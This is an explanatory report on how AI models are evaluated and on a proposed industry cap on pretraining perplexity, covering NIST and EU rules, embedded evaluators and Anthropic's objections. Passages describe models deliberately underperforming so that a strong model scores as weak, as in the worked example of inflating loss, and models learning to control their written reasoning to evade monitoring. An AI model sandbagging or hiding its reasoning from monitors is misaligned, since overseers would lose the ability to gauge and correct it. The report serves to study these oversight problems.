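NIST's draft is worded less strictly than the European code. It often uses "consider" where the code uses "will", as in "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results". But it goes further than the international guidance on analyzing and reporting results, which take up a third of the draft. It includes a practice on making only qualified claims, and treats publishing transcripts (records of what the model did) as an emerging practice.

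NIST has since moved on to other kinds of test. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a method NIST proposed in August for organizations to build their own evaluations instead of using one-size-fits-all tests. In November, NIST asked for comments on a draft about uplift, the extra help people get from AI, in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

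### The same words for different aims

Agreement is hard partly because evaluators come from research communities that developed separately. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) sorts more than 125 papers by their goals, methods and research culture, and identifies six traditions. Researchers in the benchmarking tradition usually compare systems by their average scores on a fixed set of tasks. Safety researchers more often look for the worst thing a system might do. A model that gives 999 good answers and one set of instructions for a weapon would do very well on a benchmark but fail a safety evaluation.

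The communities also use the same terms to mean different things. Burden and colleagues point out that developers and regulators use "capability evaluations" to mean tests for judging whether a model is safe to release, while businesses use it to mean tests of whether a model can take over a particular job. The AI Act uses "evaluation" both for measuring abilities and for identifying risks. The international network added a footnote explaining that it calls a set of tasks an evaluation, although others call it a benchmark.

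*Measuring what Matters*, a review of 445 benchmarks by Bean and colleagues, suggests that clearer vocabulary wouldn't be enough. A team of 29 expert reviewers took the benchmarks from papers at leading conferences on machine learning and language, and recorded how each one defined, sampled and scored the ability it was meant to measure. More than half relied on a contested definition or gave none, according to a summary in *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026). Two testers could follow identical procedures for a reasoning benchmark and still disagree about whether it tests reasoning. The network cites this review, and its advice on validity closely follows the reviewers' recommendations, starting with a precise definition of what the test measures.

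*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reviews about 100 studies from the previous ten years that criticize benchmarks. The complaints include contamination, poor documentation, commercial incentives and the habit of testing a text model once, in isolation from the people and software it will work with. Because the researchers selected critical studies, their review can show which problems worry experts but not how common those problems are, for which Bean and colleagues' counts are better evidence. Both reviews identify construct validity as a problem, and rules about prompts or logs can't fix it.

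### What to measure: accuracy or reliability?

NIST's draft concentrates on measuring what models can do. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that the draft should give equal weight to reliability. It divides reliability into consistency over repeated runs, robustness to small changes, the model's ability to predict its own failures, and the severity of those failures.

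Suppose two agents both score 70%. One always solves the same 70% of tasks, and the other has a 70% chance of solving each task. If each agent attempts every task five times, the first will succeed all five times on 70% of the tasks. The second will do so on only about 17%, since 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17. A company could give the first agent the tasks it always solves and keep the rest for people, but it could not do this with the second.

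The Princeton researchers tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs. Between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only slightly. The researchers describe the findings as preliminary, and they are promoting their own framework. The models are also at least a year old. The dispute still has practical consequences, because NIST's draft treats the number of attempts per question mainly as a tradeoff between cost and uncertainty, while the researchers want several attempts to be a basic requirement.

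### How to run the test: the same conditions or the best ones?

ARC Prize and OpenAI disagreed about which harness to use for ARC-AGI-3, and the international guidance would allow either choice. It requires the same grading for every model but lets the conditions under which models answer depend on the test's purpose.

That advice is sensible, but people can still disagree about the purpose. A laboratory can say it wants to show its model's full ability and choose the harness with the higher score, while a rival can ask for equal conditions and choose the other. Publishing both results, as ARC Prize now does, is probably the best answer for a public leaderboard. For safety tests, the EU code removes much of the choice, because a company that has promised state-of-the-art elicitation can't rely on a low score from a harness it knows is poor.

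### What a score permits anyone to conclude

Humanity's Last Exam, which introduces a very hard set of academic questions, states that high accuracy would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed-ended questions and "cutting-edge scientific knowledge". Branford and Kraft are skeptical of such claims, arguing that many prominent benchmarks mislead the public into thinking that AI is becoming more like a person, and that the companies making these comparisons profit from them. The claim about closed-ended questions is fairly safe, because the exam consists of them, but the claim about scientific knowledge needs more evidence, since a scientist also has to know which questions are worth asking.

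Even a modest claim needs an error margin. In the Canadian post's example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, which gives a 95% confidence interval from 74% to 89%. NIST has proposed more elaborate statistical models for estimating this uncertainty and tried them on the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. In many cases, the statistical models measured the uncertainty more precisely than current methods do. These methods can't establish whether a model that scores 83% on an exam is an expert.

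The international guidance does not cover how to interpret scores. The members may have had good reasons to begin with procedure, but a government usually asks for a test because it has a decision to make, and it has to interpret the score to make it.

### Who may check the results

Outside evaluators can check a laboratory's interpretation only if they can see enough of the evidence. In September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies called for evaluators to work inside their firms, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories ask that AI companies not own the evaluators or do other significant business with them, that no payment depend on the findings, and that evaluators have full editorial control. They also ask each company to admit several organizations and let them publish their disagreements.

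Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six METR employees had received access similar to that of Anthropic's staff. The company compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The two companies' terms differ from each other and from those that the EU code sets for outside researchers who study a model after its release.

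| Arrangement | What evaluators can see | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Much of what an employee can | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but has no veto |
| OpenAI and its four assessors | Whatever falls within each agreed scope | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
| EU code, after release | The most capable released version and one with the fewest safeguards, with their reasoning where available | The company can delay publication by up to 30 business days, or longer in exceptional cases |

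Anthropic's terms are better than those for METR's earlier review of its risk report, which Anthropic had the right to block. But its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. METR is experienced and works inside both companies, but a fault its methods can't detect could go unnoticed at two of the leading laboratories. That is a good reason to have several evaluators, as the letter requests. The European limit on delays is also useful, but 30 business days is about six weeks, and the company may have released a newer model by then.

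Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about the independence of these evaluators and the state of their science. Doubts about the science are harder to resolve with better contracts. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) distinguishes access from evidence and discusses how to ensure that access produces useful results.

An evaluator working inside an AI company can examine an unreleased model and its training records, but still needs a test that would reveal a dangerous ability. METR could not determine from its access whether Anthropic's models had crossed the early warning threshold for automating AI research, but the access did allow it to say publicly that the question was open. An outsider who could use only the public product might not have known that the question existed.

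### Would early standards fix poor measures in place?

Meta's release of Llama 4 in 2025 is a good argument for common rules. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said in an interview that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. If a rule had required every score to name the exact model version, Meta would have had to disclose this or lie. Common rules also help small evaluators, who lack the resources to discover every mistake themselves, and governments that want to use one another's results.

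Setting a standard is risky because it may outlast the measure it is based on. Branford and Kraft give the example of RealToxicityPrompts, a test of whether models produce hateful language. It relies on Perspective, an automatic scoring service that is about to close. Researchers have documented biases in Perspective's scores, but the test became a normal part of larger suites for checking whether AI is responsible, without any official body having to impose it. If regulators had written SWE-bench Verified into a rule in 2024, companies might still have to report their scores on it, even though OpenAI's audit has since found at least 82 flawed problems.

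One threshold in the AI Act is already becoming outdated. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The chairs who led the drafting of the code warned in 2025 that this could soon cover hundreds of models instead of the few most advanced ones. The Commission can change the threshold, but someone has to notice the problem and act on it.

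The code doesn't name particular benchmarks and instead calls for state-of-the-art evaluations. This lets the tests improve, but it leaves room for disagreement about what counts as state of the art. Benchmark scores can still affect a company's duties. A developer may skip outside evaluation for a given risk if its new model is about as safe as an earlier one that has passed the full process. One condition is that the new model scores no higher on a set of quick benchmarks. If those benchmarks are saturated, a much stronger model could get the same score as the old one. The code's other conditions should catch obvious cases, such as a known difference in ability, but the rule still gives companies a reason to prefer benchmarks on which their new model scores no higher.

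Standardizing what evaluators disclose is much safer than standardizing which tests they use, because a requirement to publish the model version, settings, error margins and conflicts of interest will still make sense when today's benchmarks are no longer used. The Canadian post supports greater alignment of this kind but warns that overly rigid rules could encourage gaming or limit innovation.

Procedural rules can also favor some measures over others. According to the international guidance, automatic grading can create "selection pressure towards constructs that are readily machine-scoreable", and evaluators should decide deliberately whether to use it. But the network has so far agreed on rules only for automatic tests. A new evaluator will therefore find the most official guidance for the tests that were already the easiest to run. Until the network covers agents and expert judgment,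 its work may add to this selection pressure.

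## Perplexity: a proposed measure for limiting AI progress

Governments have mostly agreed on how to run tests, but have not settled what anyone should be required to do in response to a score. In late November 2026 OpenAI proposed that AI laboratories use a shared measure, perplexity, to determine when to stop making their models more capable. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. IBM's speech-recognition researchers introduced it in 1977, and laboratories have long used it to guide training, so its history also helps show how far evaluations direct research.

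### How perplexity works

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it gives every possible next token a probability, and a tester can look up the probability it gave to the token that really came next. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of these probabilities:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 to the four tokens of a text. In base 2, the negative logarithms are 1, 2, 1 and 2 bits, which average 1.5 bits per token. The perplexity is 2^1.5, or about 2.83, so the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.83 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Researchers call the average itself the loss, or log-perplexity, and usually compute it with natural logarithms (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training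 is (still) not plateauing*). The loss in this example is then 1.04.

The perplexities of two models are comparable only if both use the same tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Suppose one model cuts a 400-byte text into 100 tokens and needs 2 bits for each, while another cuts it into 200 tokens and needs 1 bit for each. Their perplexities are 4 and 2, but both models predicted the whole text equally well, using 200 bits. Dividing the total bits by the length of the text gives 0.5 bits per byte for both models, which is a fair comparison on that text. The comparison may come out differently on other texts, because a model trained mostly on code will predict code better than poetry.

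### The quantity that pretraining lowers

Pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, adjusts the model to lower this loss on an enormous collection of text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then working with OpenAI, published scaling laws, formulas that predict the loss from a model's size, its training data and the computing used to train it. When data and computing aren't limiting factors, the loss is proportional to N^−0.076, where N is the number of adjustable values in the model. Each doubling of N therefore lowers the loss by about 5%, since 2^−0.076 is about 0.95.

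These formulas let a laboratory test a new method on small models and estimate how well a large one will perform before paying to train it. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on the company's internal code from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. According to Weights & Biases, which makes software for training models, OpenAI had made loss on such private material its core measure by GPT-4.5 because public tests were contaminated.

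### Abilities that came before their tests

The best-documented ability to come out of this process is learning from examples in the prompt. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 only to predict text. With a few solved sums in its prompt and no further training, it answered about 80% of new three-digit additions correctly. It could also use an invented verb in a sentence when the prompt gave the verb's meaning. OpenAI's researchers had seen weaker signs of this ability in GPT-2 and expected it to grow with scale, but they wrote the arithmetic and invented-word tests to examine what pretraining had already produced. OpenAI likewise wrote HumanEval after noticing that GPT-3 could produce simple programs.

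This is strong evidence against the idea that researchers get only the abilities they test for, but weaker evidence against the broader claim that evaluations steer research, because loss on unseen text is an evaluation too, with a very large set of tasks and a rule for scoring them. Researchers spent heavily to improve that score, and the resulting models had many abilities they hadn't specifically aimed for.

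### Did the abilities appear suddenly?

The second-largest GPT-3 model, with 13 billion adjustable values, solved two-digit additions only about half the time, while the largest, with 175 billion, got them all right. In 2022 a group led by Jason Wei called abilities like this emergent, meaning that only larger models have them and nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from smaller models' results.

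Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford replied in 2023 that much of the suddenness comes from the scoring. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, all of which must be right, and the model's chance of getting each one right rises steadily from 80% to 90% to 95%. If errors are independent, the chance of a fully correct answer is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11%, 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%, 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%

A steady gain per token can look like a leap when the metric gives no credit for near misses. Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92% of the apparent leaps in one large collection of tasks occurred under just two such metrics.

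Their argument explains many of the curves, but nine correct digits are no use to someone who needs the whole sum to be right, so the leap in usefulness can be real. A group at Tsinghua University reported in 2024 that on some tasks models do no better than guessing until their pretraining loss falls below a certain point, even under metrics that give partial credit. If that is right, a laboratory could predict a model's loss accurately and still be surprised by what the model can do, which matters a great deal for anyone setting a limit on loss.

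### OpenAI's proposal

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki argued that laboratories should use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. He suggested common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone.

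On November 30 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the limits can loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow, and that a laboratory must show it has enough safeguards before it passes each limit. The first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules.

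Pachocki also published the loss of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed set of the company's own code. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives some of the figures: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. A program that used the models to compress the code would need about 16% less space with the third of these than with GPT-4.

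Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.7. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated for METR that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by 0.156 a year. At the recent rate, the loss would fall from 0.76 to Pachocki's range in five or six months, compared with roughly three years at the earlier rate.

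### Why perplexity?

Pachocki's main reason for using perplexity is that pretraining supplies most of a model's intelligence, which the many other methods for improving models mainly harness. Perplexity measures the result of pretraining directly. A model also can't memorize the test if the text is kept out of its training data, and perplexity can keep falling long after models reach top scores on ordinary benchmarks.

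Under a limit on computing, the usual alternative, a laboratory could keep improving its models by training them more efficiently. The improvement would still show up in the loss. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report training that exceeded that level.

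The need to monitor models is another reason to focus on pretraining. OpenAI looks for harmful intentions by reading the reasoning its models write before they answer. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, reports that better pretraining makes models much smarter even without written reasoning, which makes this method less dependable. A limit on loss would therefore restrict one of the things that make models harder to monitor.

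### Anthropic's figures and objections

Kaplan, the lead author of the 2020 scaling laws, is now Anthropic's chief science officer. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on December 4, gives Anthropic's own loss curve and includes an offer to collaborate on shared measures. The curve runs from the first Claude in 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. 机器之心 reports that the November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors and is clearly more capable than Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. Laboratories usually keep such figures secret, so the proposal has already changed what two of them disclose. Outsiders can compare only the slopes of the two curves, because each company measured loss on its own code.

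Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three problems with using it as a limit: it misses gains from reinforcement learning, companies can manipulate it, and a cap would push them toward more reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese report on the reply, lists some of the evidence for the first problem. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on AECI, an index of overall ability. OpenAI's models differ even more:

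| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, the index rose by 22 points while the loss hardly changed. A cap at 0.90 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Pachocki had acknowledged that perplexity doesn't account for advances outside pretraining, so the two scientists disagree mainly about how much this weakens the proposal.

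### What laboratories would do under a cap

In a third objection, Kaplan predicts that a rule would shift research from pretraining to reinforcement learning. A laboratory that had reached the agreed loss couldn't do another large pretraining run without producing a model it isn't allowed to build, but it could still use the same computers and researchers to improve its existing models through reinforcement learning. As long as competitors had the same choice, each would have a strong reason to make this shift.

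OpenAI's history suggests that the shift could sustain progress for a long time. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) points out that the company's loss hardly changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Yet Epoch AI found that from April 2024 the best score on its combined capabilities index grew almost twice as fast as before, at about the time laboratories turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. They did so without any rule limiting pretraining, and a cap would give them another reason to follow a path they already know is profitable.

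It is less clear how far later training could improve a model under the cap. Raschka describes pretraining as giving a model knowledge that later training helps it use, so gains from reinforcement learning might shrink if the underlying model never improved. But *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, says today's pretrained models may already be good enough for later training to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter systems despite the cap.

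The shift would probably also change which abilities improve. Reinforcement learning favors tasks that a program can score, so a cap on loss could increase the influence of automatic graders and widen the gap in performance between tasks that are easy to check and those that aren't.

Whether this would make models more dangerous depends on how much of their reasoning people can observe. Pachocki writes that a model with good values can learn to reason its way around them if it is trained enough on very hard goals, which supports Kaplan's worry. But abilities that depend on written reasoning are easier to monitor than abilities a model can use without writing anything down, so a cap might also keep more of a model's thinking visible. That advantage would shrink as models got better at controlling what they write, which Pachocki reports is already happening.

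Pretraining research wouldn't stop either, because laboratories could keep testing better methods on small models and save them for later. Larsen and colleagues call these saved improvements an overhang. If someone relaxed or broke the limit, a laboratory could apply them all at once, and a thief could steal them before then. They still support the proposal, because an overhang makes things worse overall only if the later rush does more harm than the delay did good.

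### Making a model look worse

Laboratories normally want high benchmark scores, but a limit would give them a reason to make a strong model seem weak. Larsen and colleagues imagine a capable model that never uses the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any token containing a Z, and because the negative logarithm of zero is infinite, its perplexity on ordinary text is also infinite.

An auditor would notice that, but a smaller distortion could be enough. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.70 on a 1,000-token text, and its developer trains it to give ten of those tokens a probability of one in a billion. Each of the ten now adds about 20.7 to the total loss. The average rises by about 0.2, to about 0.9, which puts the model close to GPT-4's level even though it predicts the other 99% of the text as well as before.

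Auditors could inspect the training methods and data, and train the model briefly to see whether its loss drops back quickly, as testers do to find hidden abilities. They would find it harder to judge a company with an ordinary reason for changing its tokenizer or training its models to predict several tokens at once. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily create a common dataset for all the companies, which would at least end their reliance on private code.

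### Choosing the number

Even an honestly reported perplexity doesn't show what a model can do. A model gets a low perplexity by being confident when it is right, and *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that the model with lower perplexity isn't always the more accurate one. Suppose two models answer a set of questions, each with two possible answers. The first gives the right answer a probability of 0.55 every time, so it is always correct and has a perplexity of 1.82. The second gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 on nine questions out of ten and 0.01 on the tenth. It is wrong 10% of the time, but its perplexity is only about 1.6.

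Altman and Brockman want limits relative to people, but there is no reliable figure for human perplexity. *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction* questions an estimate of 12, which came from asking people to rate how human various sentences seemed, then extending a curve from weak language models far beyond the data. If models passed people at predicting text long before they could do research, comparing them on this task can't show how far ahead models are on others.

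Nobody knows the lowest possible loss on real text either, as Pachocki acknowledges. thezvi reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suggested the steep recent fall could also be partly an artifact, and that OpenAI admits its test set is small. thezvi doubts that this explains the curve. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, made the more troubling point that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI could connect 0.76 with groundbreaking mathematics only after a model had produced such mathematics.

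### Other measures and combinations

A combined index such as Epoch AI's includes gains from reinforcement learning, but it depends on benchmarks that saturate and on how well testers elicit each model's abilities. METR's time horizon has the same problems, and one version of its tasks is already too easy for the best models. A laboratory could also deliberately score badly on either measure.

Kaplan's stated aim is to avoid AI improving itself without human oversight, which suggests measuring self-improvement directly. oaoage reports that Kaplan wants to combine measures of overall ability, models' skill at evading monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI does itself, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company allocates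 its computing power. If those figures separated pretraining from reinforcement learning, they could also be used to test Kaplan's prediction about a cap.

Such measures would measure the danger more directly than perplexity does, but outsiders would find them harder to check. When METR assessed how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

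A waiting period doesn't require measuring a model's ability. On November 30, the day of Altman and Brockman's post, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei announced that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, and that it had postponed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Amodei wanted time to improve security and alignment. A fixed delay is easy to define, but it is just as long for a harmless model as for a dangerous one.

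A combination would probably work better than any of these rules alone. A cap on loss could restrain pretraining, while tests of finished models covered what reinforcement learning adds. A laboratory would have to show stronger safeguards once it reached either limit. Larsen and colleagues would also restrict research into better pretraining methods, to keep the overhang small. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, would give at least as much attention to how much of the development work AI does and whether people are getting better at monitoring it. All of these combinations need an outside body with access to unreleased models and the authority to say that a laboratory has reached a limit, and OpenAI's proposal doesn't name one.
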